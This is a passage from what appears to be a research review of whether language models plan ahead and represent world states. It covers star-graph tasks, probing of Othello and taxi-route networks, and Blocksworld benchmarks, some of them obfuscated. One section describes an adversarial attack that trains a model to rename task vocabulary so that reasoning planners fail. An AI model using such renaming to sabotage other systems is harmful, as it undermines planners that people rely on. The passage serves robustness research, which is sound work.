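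The shortcut works for every token except the first step, so the network must learn the whole backward search from that one token. It learns poorly this way because its predictions don't improve until every step of the search is right. With C possible operations at each of l steps, there are Cˡ combinations to search. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) shows that the remaining problem is at least as hard as parity, the task of telling whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is very hard for transformers to learn because changing any one item changes the answer.

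Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three kinds of network on 200,000 graphs per experiment: a small transformer, a pre-trained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The networks learned the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d paths, they chose the right path about 1/d of the time, no better than guessing. When given a random first step, they nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it was the wrong one.

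Training the networks to write the answer backwards, from goal to start, greatly improved their results because every step became a simple lookup. The researchers also tried hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks could not learn even the training examples. When it worked, the networks learned the points near the goal first and then worked back towards the start.

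### Is it a test of planning?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same problem affects tasks such as writing stories, where an author needs to know the twist before writing the opening. Later work has shown that the failure depends on details of the star-graph task, which makes the finding harder to generalise.

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure and found that it persisted when the network had to predict only the first step. Learning the shortcut therefore doesn't block the solution directly. The network fails because it gets no help with the intermediate steps. Keeping the links of each path in order and putting the question before the graph made the task easy. Frydenlund also proved that a transformer of the type used in language models can represent a solution even when the links are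 shuffled, so the difficulty is in learning it.

In a follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several ways to make small star graphs learnable while keeping next-token prediction and teacher forcing. One was to replace some of the correct earlier tokens with blanks or random ones. Another was to set the goal partway along a path in some training examples, and a third was to mix paths of different lengths. Frydenlund's explanation is that each change gives the network easier versions of the same search, from which it can build up to the full one. All these methods became less reliable as the graphs grew.

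Frydenlund also doubts that the task measures planning. In one experiment, the network first had to write out the two ends of each path as a pair. It could identify one end but usually failed to find the matching one, although following a single path involves no choice. This suggests the difficulty is piecing a path together from shuffled links. That is a fair objection to treating the task as a model of all planning, but planning includes working out which first step leads to the goal, and a network that can't follow links can't do that.

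Multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek used for its V3 model, trains a network to predict several upcoming tokens at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on star graphs with two paths of five points each. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Predicting one extra token raised it to 100% with 500,000 examples. For a simplified transformer, they proved that the extra prediction trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then look up the point before it.

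They then used graphs that branch at every point, where the shortcut no longer works. Ordinary training now improved with more data, though multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On a standard type of logic puzzle that requires satisfying many conditions at once, ordinary training scored 10.4% and predicting seven tokens at a time scored 87.5%. But in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on some star graphs, while a network trained to predict its own next internal state succeeded on all of them.

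Path length matters a great deal. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained networks to give only the first step. A small transformer learned to choose the right one when each path had three points after the start, but not when each had four, the shortest length Frydenlund had tried. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B succeeded with five points. With seven, GPT-5.4 still did better than chance with reasoning switched off and solved examples in the prompt.

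Models that had learned from shorter paths could handle paths of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on paths of six or more steps learned nothing. This fits the view that the search is hard to discover but easier to extend. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search before answering, they learned to solve twenty-step paths after only 20 training updates.

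Ordinary text is more varied than any of these graphs. It mixes short and long problems, and people often write out their reasoning, so it probably contains much of the help that the original task lacked. The experiments refute the claim that next-token prediction can never teach a network to look ahead. They also show that next-token prediction can fail on a task that looks trivial if the training examples never break it into smaller parts.

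### Predicting one's own answers

The model in the three-card game went wrong because it rated its first card as if a random player would pick the next two. An agent avoids this mistake if it can predict what it would do at later points, including points it may never reach.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested a simple form of this ability in *Looking Inward*. They described a prompt to a model and asked about the answer it would give, without letting it write the answer first. For example, the model might have to predict the second character of its answer, or whether the answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They fine-tuned models to make such predictions about themselves, then fine-tuned other models on the same records of behaviour.

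The models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, even when the other model was more capable. Llama 3 70B was right about its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. Since both had trained on records of Llama's behaviour, Llama seems to have had other information about itself. Perhaps it partly worked out its answer internally and then identified the property it was asked about, which is close to what a planner needs to do. In another test, after researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour.

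This worked only for simple tasks with short answers. The models did not do well on tasks that were more complex or differed much from their training. A plan with many steps would be harder still, because each later choice depends on the results of earlier ones.

In related studies, researchers ask a model how a case would have to differ for its answer to change. Suppose a model predicts from a person's age, education and job that their income is low. The researchers ask it to edit the description so that it would predict a high income. The edit is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation, and researchers can easily check it by giving the model the edited description as a new case.

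In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. When any edit was allowed, the models usually produced one that worked but changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest such edit, they often changed too little and gave the same answer as before. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) likewise found in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* that models' answers to the edited cases often disagreed with what their explanations implied.

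The models could evidently identify roughly what kind of change would matter, but not where their own answers would switch. A model can find a large edit that works using general knowledge alone, since almost anyone would expect a surgeon to earn more than a cleaner, but finding the smallest edit requires knowledge of the particular model. A planner needs this more precise knowledge near the limit of its abilities, for instance when deciding whether to start a proof it may be unable to finish. None of these studies tested predictions about a sequence of moves, so they are only indirect evidence about planning.

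### What training on a model's own actions can fix

Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs is now a standard part of post-training, so current assistants are no longer trained only to predict human text. This training helps with some of these limits more than others.

Reinforcement learning acts most directly on predictor-policy incoherence. The reward depends on what the model does after its first move, so a promising opening stops looking bad once the model can follow it up. Retraining on wins in the three-card game is a simple form of this. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a similar process in a simplified setting where the training data mix short answers with long ones that include the working. In that setting, the first round of training on rewarded answers is next-token prediction on the same mixture in different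 proportions.

Changing the proportions helps only if the model already makes the right moves some of the time. If a plan needs twenty correct choices in a row and the model makes each with a probability of 1/2, about one attempt in a million will succeed. Lu and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models on causal questions. The benefit may also be limited to situations like those in training, since a model learns little from its own play in one game about how well it would play a different one.

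The effect of retraining on auto-suggestive delusions depends on whether the failures stay in the training data. If the model that imitates the stock trader retrained only on its profitable trades, it would keep predicting a profit every time, because every purchase in those records came before a rise, just as in the expert's records. In the padlock experiment, the failed attempts stayed in the data, so the model could learn that its guesses were often wrong.

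Reinforcement learning usually penalises failures, but it trains the model to choose actions that earn reward and may not correct its predictions about the world. It will discourage an unfounded guess about who wrote a paper if the grader checks the name, but the habit of guessing can survive or even grow stronger if the grader can't tell. Ortega and colleagues similarly warn that adding a model's own text to its training data by itself only confirms the model's errors.

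Douglas and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers might keep these limits on purpose. Developers might choose training data that leave a powerful model mistaken about what it can control or which long sequences of actions it could complete, to make it less capable of dangerous plans.

The star-graph failure is harder to fix with rewards alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubted that reinforcement learning could help a model that cannot plan, because it might almost never produce the right plan by chance. But on a graph with two paths, a model that guesses is right half the time, so rewards would be frequent. Even then, a reward for choosing the right first step contains no more information than the correct answer, which ordinary training already provided.

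Reinforcement learning can help more when the model can write before it answers. If a reasoning model happens to trace the path back from the goal, it will get the answer right, and the reward will make it more likely to do so again. The model can also try routes that no training example contained. This could matter because, under the assumptions of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the next-token objective doesn't constrain what the model predicts for a combination of current position and goal that the training paths never include. Both advantages may contribute to reasoning models' better scores on planning tests, but a model that must give its first step immediately has neither.

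## Whether models represent the situation they reason about

A language model that must answer immediately can use only what its network works out internally. Critics often infer from wrong answers that nothing in the network represents the situation in question. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A system with a world model could work out the effects of a change.
2. Language models give wrong answers when someone changes a fact or a rule.
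3. Therefore language models have no world model.

Accuracy usually falls when a problem is changed, but seldom to zero. The remaining correct answers should count as evidence for a world model if the wrong ones count as evidence against it. Some of the loss is also easy to reverse. For example, worked examples corrected most of GPT-4's errors in base 9.

The bigger weakness is that the argument relies on what a system with a world model "could" do. Its conclusion follows only if such a system *would* work out the effects of every change, and belief bias shows that people don't always do so. Three taxi drivers might take the same wrong turn after the police close a road, each for a different reason. The first knows a few routes by heart but not how the streets connect. The second has hundreds of rules of thumb, such as turning left at the church when heading for the station, which cover most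 journeys but do not add up to a map. The third has an accurate map but has lost her place on it. A passenger can't tell from one wrong turn which driver he has.

When a language model answers incorrectly, it may have no representation of the situation, a collection of rules that each cover only part of it, or a sound representation that it fails to use. We can't tell which from the wrong answer alone.

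### Ways to tell them apart

Comprehension checks, like the one for addition in base 9, show whether a model has understood a change, but not whether it represents the consequences. Researchers test for this by examining the network's activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They use a simple classifier, called a probe, to decode facts about the situation from the activity, then alter the activity to see whether the network's answers change accordingly. Butkus and Kriegeskorte did this with their small transformer.

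| Experiment | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | The model understood the change | Whether it can work out what follows |
| Decoding | The activity contains information about the situation | Whether the network uses it |
| Intervention on the activity | The network uses the information | Whether it would do so in another task |
| Strengthening the decoded signal | Poor use of sound information caused some of the errors | Why the signal was weak |
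| Training on a new task in the same world | What the network learned carries over | (If negative) what the network does represent |

### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and these then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games, written as lists of moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of training every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings.

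Probes decoded each square's contents with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the network's activity so that the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce. In effect, the researchers gave the network a counterfactual premise about one square, and the network kept the rest of the board and applied the usual rules.

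Melanie Mitchell, one of the critics in the dispute about letter puzzles, was unconvinced at first. She explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) that the successful probes were small neural networks, powerful enough to work out the board themselves from a compressed list of moves, and that simpler linear probes had failed. Neel Nanda and colleagues answered this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and by Mitchell's account these probes were 99.5% accurate. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a method other than probing and also found support for a learned board in seven model families.

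Mitchell describes a 2024 project in which student researchers found that the network keeps track of the board with many narrow rules. One rule marked B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when a player had just moved to A4 and discs occupied B4 and C4. Individual rules were sometimes wrong or contradicted each other, but together they nearly always produced the right board. A network can therefore represent the board and still update that representation with a patchwork of local rules. Such specific rules would not easily transfer if the game changed. Mitchell gives the example of a 10-by-10 board.

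To study changed rules directly, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on pairs of games, such as ordinary Othello and a version that removes trapped discs instead of turning them over. Each network represented the board in much the same way for both games, because probes trained on one game could be used to alter the board representation in the other almost as well as probes trained on that game. By changing activity in the middle layers, they could also switch which game's rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both. But each network had trained on 20 million games of each kind, whereas a changed rule in a prompt may be new to a language model.

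### Detours in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that choosing legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it has no information about the board, because columns rarely fill up.

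Researchers trained transformers on taxi journeys between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each journey listed a start, a destination and the direction of every move, such as north or south-west. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on a map with slightly altered distances, and another on random routes. Nearly all the moves the networks predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes produced by the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

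The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's move with the legal move it rated lowest. When they replaced 1% of moves, 66% of the journeys from the network trained on shortest routes were valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 6% were. The network trained on wanderings did much better, but only 51% of its journeys were valid when they replaced 75% of its moves.

Another test compared two routes to the same crossing. A network that keeps track of its position should allow the same onward journeys after either route, but even the network trained on wanderings did this in only about half of cases. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by that network's directions, and it contained impossible streets and flyovers. Correct directions with random errors added at the same rate gave a far more accurate map, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the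 result. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

### A map with a weak position signal

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity of the network trained on wanderings and found an accurate map. At 99.6% of crossings, they could decode the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. When they changed the represented position to another crossing next to the destination, the network made the right move for the new crossing in 93% of trials, compared with 8% when they substituted a random crossing. They also inserted a crossing into the activity and followed it with a move. For 76.6% of streets, the signal that grew most was the one for the correct next crossing.

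The network made illegal moves because it represented its current position incorrectly. It stores thousands of crossings as overlapping patterns of activity. The signal for the current crossing weakens late in a long journey when the destination is still far away, a combination that rarely occurred in training. The signal for a different crossing can then become stronger, and the network may make a move that is legal only at that crossing. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position signal after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

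This is good evidence that the network had a sound representation but used it unreliably, although more than a quarter of the detour journeys still failed after the repair. Unreliable use also explains the results of the test with two routes to one crossing. In all 146 pairs that the researchers inspected, the network had the right position at the end of both routes, and the errors came during the onward journey.

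The original conclusion holds up better for the networks trained on shortest routes. In the one with unaltered distances, Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 12.7% of crossings to the same standard, although it did have a usable representation of the destination's direction. Vafa and colleagues' own probe had read the network's position correctly 91% of the time, so the result depends on the method. The detour test had shown that these networks were more fragile than the one trained on random walks, but it could not show that that network had a good map and kept losing track of its position.

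### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether what a network learns for one task carries over to another. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planets' positions in simulated solar systems. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

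F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on examples of these forces, the network still predicted them badly. The researchers used a program to find formulas that fitted the predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one of them, force was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

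The comparison is somewhat unfair because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain little information about one of the numbers in the formula. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which can be worked out from the positions. The five formulas also don't necessarily mean that the network had five laws, since such a program will return some formula even for predictions that follow no law.

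Predicting an orbit doesn't require the concept of force. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them. The network may likewise have represented orbits well enough to extend them, but not in a form that helped it work out forces. Whether the network has a world model therefore depends partly on which questions that world model is supposed to help answer.

The same study suggests why next-token training might produce such gaps. When networks trained on Othello moves learned to write out the board, they often got squares wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. Training to predict the next move does little to make a network distinguish boards that allow the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, where crossings with the same legal moves had similar patterns of activity. But that network could still tell the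 crossings apart. The grouping also helped it, because a network that confuses two similar crossings will usually still choose a legal move.

### Structures learned from a prompt

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned one small world from a huge number of examples, but a large language model given a counterfactual premise has to set up the situation from a prompt. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle involving three people when the clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowable.

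In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such failures by assigning unrelated words to the points of a hidden grid. They gave models a long walk across the grid, written as a list of the words along it. They then showed the models examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down, and asked them to apply it to a new word.

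Inside the open-weight Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, the representations of words for neighbouring points became more alike, so the models' internal activity came to mirror the grid. Yet the models were only about 40% accurate on a 4-by-4 grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule was not the main cause of the low accuracy. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if researchers can decode it but it plays no part in the model's response.

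GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which could write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words formed a line but very poorly on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. Researchers outside the companies can't examine these models' internal activity, so Lepori and colleagues asked the Gemini models to describe the hidden structure. They usually identified it as a grid, but this doesn't show that they represented where each word belonged.

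Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a way to make models use the grid more. They put up to 32 solved problems before the test, each with its own walk and its own assignment of words to points, and accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. Probes could decode the grid about equally well with or without the solved problems, so the representation had not improved. But erasing the grid from the models' activity hurt performance more when the solved problems were present, even after allowing for the effect of erasing something unrelated.

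The solved problems had therefore made the models rely more on a representation they already had. Some of the gain also came from shortcuts, such as eliminating unlikely words. The researchers have not yet extended the internal analysis to larger models. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a language model can fail at a task while representing the situation correctly. Worked examples may have helped GPT-4 in base 9 in a similar way, by getting it to use a method of carrying it had already learned.

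### What the two sides claim

Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs is developing an alternative to language models, says a world model must predict the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that a system with such a model can search for actions that lead to a goal, but that "there's no search in a pure LLM". He adds that developers cannot train a model for every question, so a model that seems brilliant on one question may fail on a slightly different version of it. According to Brown University (2026), he sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end.

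LeCun's point about search concerns how the models work, so it doesn't depend on the argument from wrong answers, but it is harder to apply to current systems. He doesn't count a system as a pure language model if a separate network rates its candidate answers. Reasoning models can propose and reject candidates within one chain of thought, without a separate network to rate them. Researchers have also found words in a network's activity that were planned for later in its output.

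Mitchell requires a world model to capture causes, to be abstract rather than a large set of associations, and to be easy for the system to use. In February 2025 she judged that claims that language models have such world models were "not yet supported by strong evidence", though she accepted some evidence from networks trained on Othello, chess and mazes. She thinks people probably also use a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb. The map inside the taxi network is further evidence from a narrow domain, so it does little to answer her doubts about language models. The work on hidden grids is more relevant, but the models in it often failed to meet her requirement of easy use.

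Others think the internal evidence already shows that language models represent the situations they reason about. Quanta Magazine names Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah among the experts who found it obvious that language models contain small-scale models of reality. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the Othello network as a compelling example of a system that updates its internal picture as a situation changes. *From Tokens to States* (2026) asserts that language models develop internal world models, and cites the finding that Llama 2 encodes geographical locations and dates. But a model could encode the locations of Paris and Rome without being able to infer what would follow if Paris were in Italy.

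Beckmann and colleagues prefer to ask which abilities a network has, and when they work together, rather than whether it has a world model. That single label is too coarse for their taxi network. The network represents crossings, moves and the crossings those moves lead to, which is close to LeCun's state, action and next state. But in the mechanisms they describe, each move depends on the legal options and the direction of the destination, not on a comparison of whole routes. The network can therefore represent where a move leads without using that information to plan a journey.

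## What planning tests show

A network can represent where a move leads and still choose its moves badly, so researchers also test whether its plans work. A computer can check this, which makes the results easier to settle than the answers to most questions about false premises.

### A task with three blocks

Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research, has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, with a green block beside them. The goal is a tower with blue on green and green on red.

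The state is a list of facts: red is on blue, blue and green are on the table, nothing is on red or green, and the hand is empty. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can do it, and effects, which change the list.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, the hand is empty |
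| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y |

This plan reaches the goal:

1. Unstack red from blue.
2. Put down red.
3. Pick up green.
4. Stack green on red.
5. Pick up blue.
6. Stack blue on green.

The order matters. If the hand put blue on green as soon as blue was free, it would meet half the goal, but it would have to take blue off again before it could put green on red.

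A program called a validator checks the plan action by action. If s₀ is the starting state and sₜ is the state after action aₜ, a plan of T actions is valid when the preconditions of every aₜ hold in sₜ₋₁ and the goal holds in the final state, s_T. A plan that began with picking up blue would fail at the first action, because red is on top of it. Any plan that works will pass, even if it is roundabout or the researchers did not expect it.

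Nothing in this task is hidden, so it requires no abduction, only predictions about interventions.

### Taking away the familiar words

A model might write a plausible plan without using the rules, because "pick up" and "stack" often follow each other in ordinary text. Obfuscated planning tasks remove this cue by replacing the names of actions, facts and objects with random strings. The rule for unstacking might become "you can qx7 X from Y if v3k X Y, m9t X and p2w". The prompt still contains every precondition and effect, and the same sequence of actions still solves the task.

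Changing only the names makes the comparison fairer than in most changed-rule tasks, such as addition in base 9, where the new version may itself be harder. Conventional planning programs use names only as labels, and they do equally well on both versions. A solver that follows the stated rules should therefore still find a plan, while one that relies on familiar words should fail.

Success on an obfuscated task is more informative than failure, because familiar words cannot explain a success. A model that fails may never have used the rules, or it may have lost track of which string was which, as a person might.

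### The early failures

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University began testing language models on such tasks in 2022. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. They also used two obfuscated versions, known as Mystery Blocksworld. One replaced the names with misleading words and the other with random strings. A year later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, repeated the tests with the reasoning model o1-preview. ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model.)

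| Solver | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with one solved example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-preview, with no example | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People did much better than GPT-4 on the ordinary version. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3 on 1,000 solved tasks raised its score only to about 20%. The researchers concluded that language models could not plan by themselves, even in such a simple setting. *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark built from these tasks, attributes GPT-4's successes to pattern matching, because reasoning should still have worked after the names were changed.

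The models' faulty plans still helped a conventional planner, which could repair them with less searching than it needed to plan from scratch. GPT-4 also improved when given a validator's feedback on its errors. Kambhampati's group has since argued for combining language models with outside checkers, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo.

The results for o1-preview fit the original conclusion less well. Valmeekam and colleagues described it as an approximate reasoner, whereas they regarded earlier models as approximate retrievers. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 steps. When they made the goal impossible, it correctly identified the task as unsolvable in 27% of cases and gave a full plan in 54%. It also cost $42.12 per 100 tasks, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer.

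### Language models against conventional planners

Later generations of models did better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on eight kinds of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They revised the study in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 45 new tasks of each kind, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The tasks were far larger than the earlier ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps.

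Each model got the rules and the task in a formal planning language, a short checklist, and solved examples from two other kinds of task. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validator checked its answer. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
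| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (conventional planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Every model that solved any tasks with the familiar names solved fewer without them, so the names still help. GPT-4.1 solved none, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini made up for the missing meanings by reasoning for longer, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

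Gemini may have succeeded because it recognised familiar tasks even though every name was a random string. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently identified four of the eight kinds of task from their structure alone. If it recognised the box-pushing game Sokoban, for example, it could have used methods it had learned for that game.

| Kind of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Scorpion Maidu |
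|---|---|---|---|
| *Recognised* | | | |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban (an agent pushes boxes) | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| *Not recognised* | | | |
| Childsnack (a kitchen serves sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic (a lift carries passengers) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (vehicles explore a planet) | 16 | 15 | 31 |
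| Spanner (an agent collects tools) | 45 | 44 | 30 |

Gemini's total fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 and from 141 to 134. If recognition explained the results, the total should have fallen more where Gemini did not recognise the task. The reasoning might omit some resemblances that helped, but these figures make it hard to attribute the success to remembered tasks.

Gemini's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from two kinds of task with repetitive solutions, Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini solved 89 of those tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. On the other six kinds combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini solved 156.

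In Blocksworld, Gemini often took every block down to the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up, as in the three-block plan above. This method always works, so the model can score well without comparing alternatives. It must still apply the rules correctly for hundreds of steps, which earlier models could not do. Foresight matters more in Sokoban, because the agent cannot pull a box back out of a corner, and Gemini solved only a third of the tasks there.

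The conventional planners typically solved tasks within seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. DeepSeek-R1 takes up more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory before it starts planning. A conventional planner therefore remains the sensible choice in most cases where a formal description of the task already exists. However, the study overturns the earlier conclusion about what language models can do. Corrêa and colleagues say that the question of whether these models can plan "is settling", and I agree in cases where the model reasons at length before writing the plan.

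### A very different account from October 2026

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, start from the position that language models perform poorly on classical planning. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, replacing a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones.

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
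| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

The model never declined to answer, but it produced more actions that were malformed or broke the rules. Since the tasks stayed the same, the change of names must have caused most of the drop, although there were only 40 tasks and the model solved 11 fewer.

These tasks were much easier than those of Corrêa and colleagues. They had two to eight blocks and could each be solved in ten actions or fewer. The difference lies mainly in the model. Qwen 2.5-72B dates from 2024 and was not trained to reason at length. Debnath and colleagues limited its output to 2,048 tokens and told it to return only the final list of actions, while Gemini could use about thirty times as many tokens on its reasoning alone.

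The two papers therefore agree more than their opening pages suggest. GPT-4.1, which also lacks training in long reasoning, did even worse than Qwen when the names were removed. Debnath and colleagues say they could not afford to test the leading commercial models, and they make no claim about them. They base their general statement about language models on earlier work, including a 2023 finding about the frontier models of that time.

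Some of their other results also make the size of the drop uncertain. On separate sets of 40 tasks, the same Qwen model solved 30.0% of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35.0% of renamed ones. The pool of 126 Blocksworld tasks included 15 whose goal was already met at the start, so some of the 40 may have needed no plan.

### Names chosen to mislead

Stronger models can still fail when someone chooses the names in a task to make them fail. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to rename everything in a task, rewarding it when a DeepSeek reasoning model then failed to find a valid plan.

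On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of tasks with the original names, 56% with random English words and 33% with deliberately misleading names. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not used in the training, solved 92%, 44% and 40% in the same three conditions. In a game where an agent must find a key and unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 83% to 14%.

The researchers then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the misleading names meant. In a simple game about walking to an object, it recovered most of the meanings. When the researchers rewrote the tasks using its translations, it planned well again. It could therefore interpret the rules and make the plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. This resembles the hidden-grid experiments, in which models represented a structure without using it.

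GPT-4 had shown no such hidden ability. It solved only 10% of the tasks even when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a translation of Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary terms. Models can therefore fail renamed tasks for different reasons, even when their scores are similar.

Unlike random strings, misleading names also test whether a reader can follow a rule that conflicts with what they have learned. Using "lift" to mean "put down" is like using a plus sign to mean "multiply". People would probably make mistakes too, but the study did not test them. It also left out the Gemini models that had done best with random strings.

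### Direct answers, written reasoning and tools

Whether a language model can plan depends heavily on what it may do between reading the task and giving the plan.

A model that must name its first action immediately can look ahead only during a single pass through its network. If it writes a whole plan, it gets another pass for every token and can refer back to its earlier actions. Scores for direct answers therefore reflect both looking ahead and working things out along the way. Tests that require only the first action better isolate what the model can do in a single pass. On the star graphs, models could pass such a test only when the paths were short.

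Written reasoning lets a model record each state, notice that a route has failed and go back. The models in Corrêa and colleagues' study had no tools, so their successes relied on this kind of reasoning. Training can teach models to recover from failed routes. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues trained small models on their own failed attempts as well as on correct solutions, with an instruction that returned them to the last useful point. This raised the share of Blocksworld tasks they solved by 13 percentage points compared with training on correct solutions alone. The gain was 72.7 points on a maze-like task that revealed dead ends only after the model had entered them. Reinforcement learning may also help by reducing predictor-policy incoherence, the tendency to undervalue an opening that the model could follow up.

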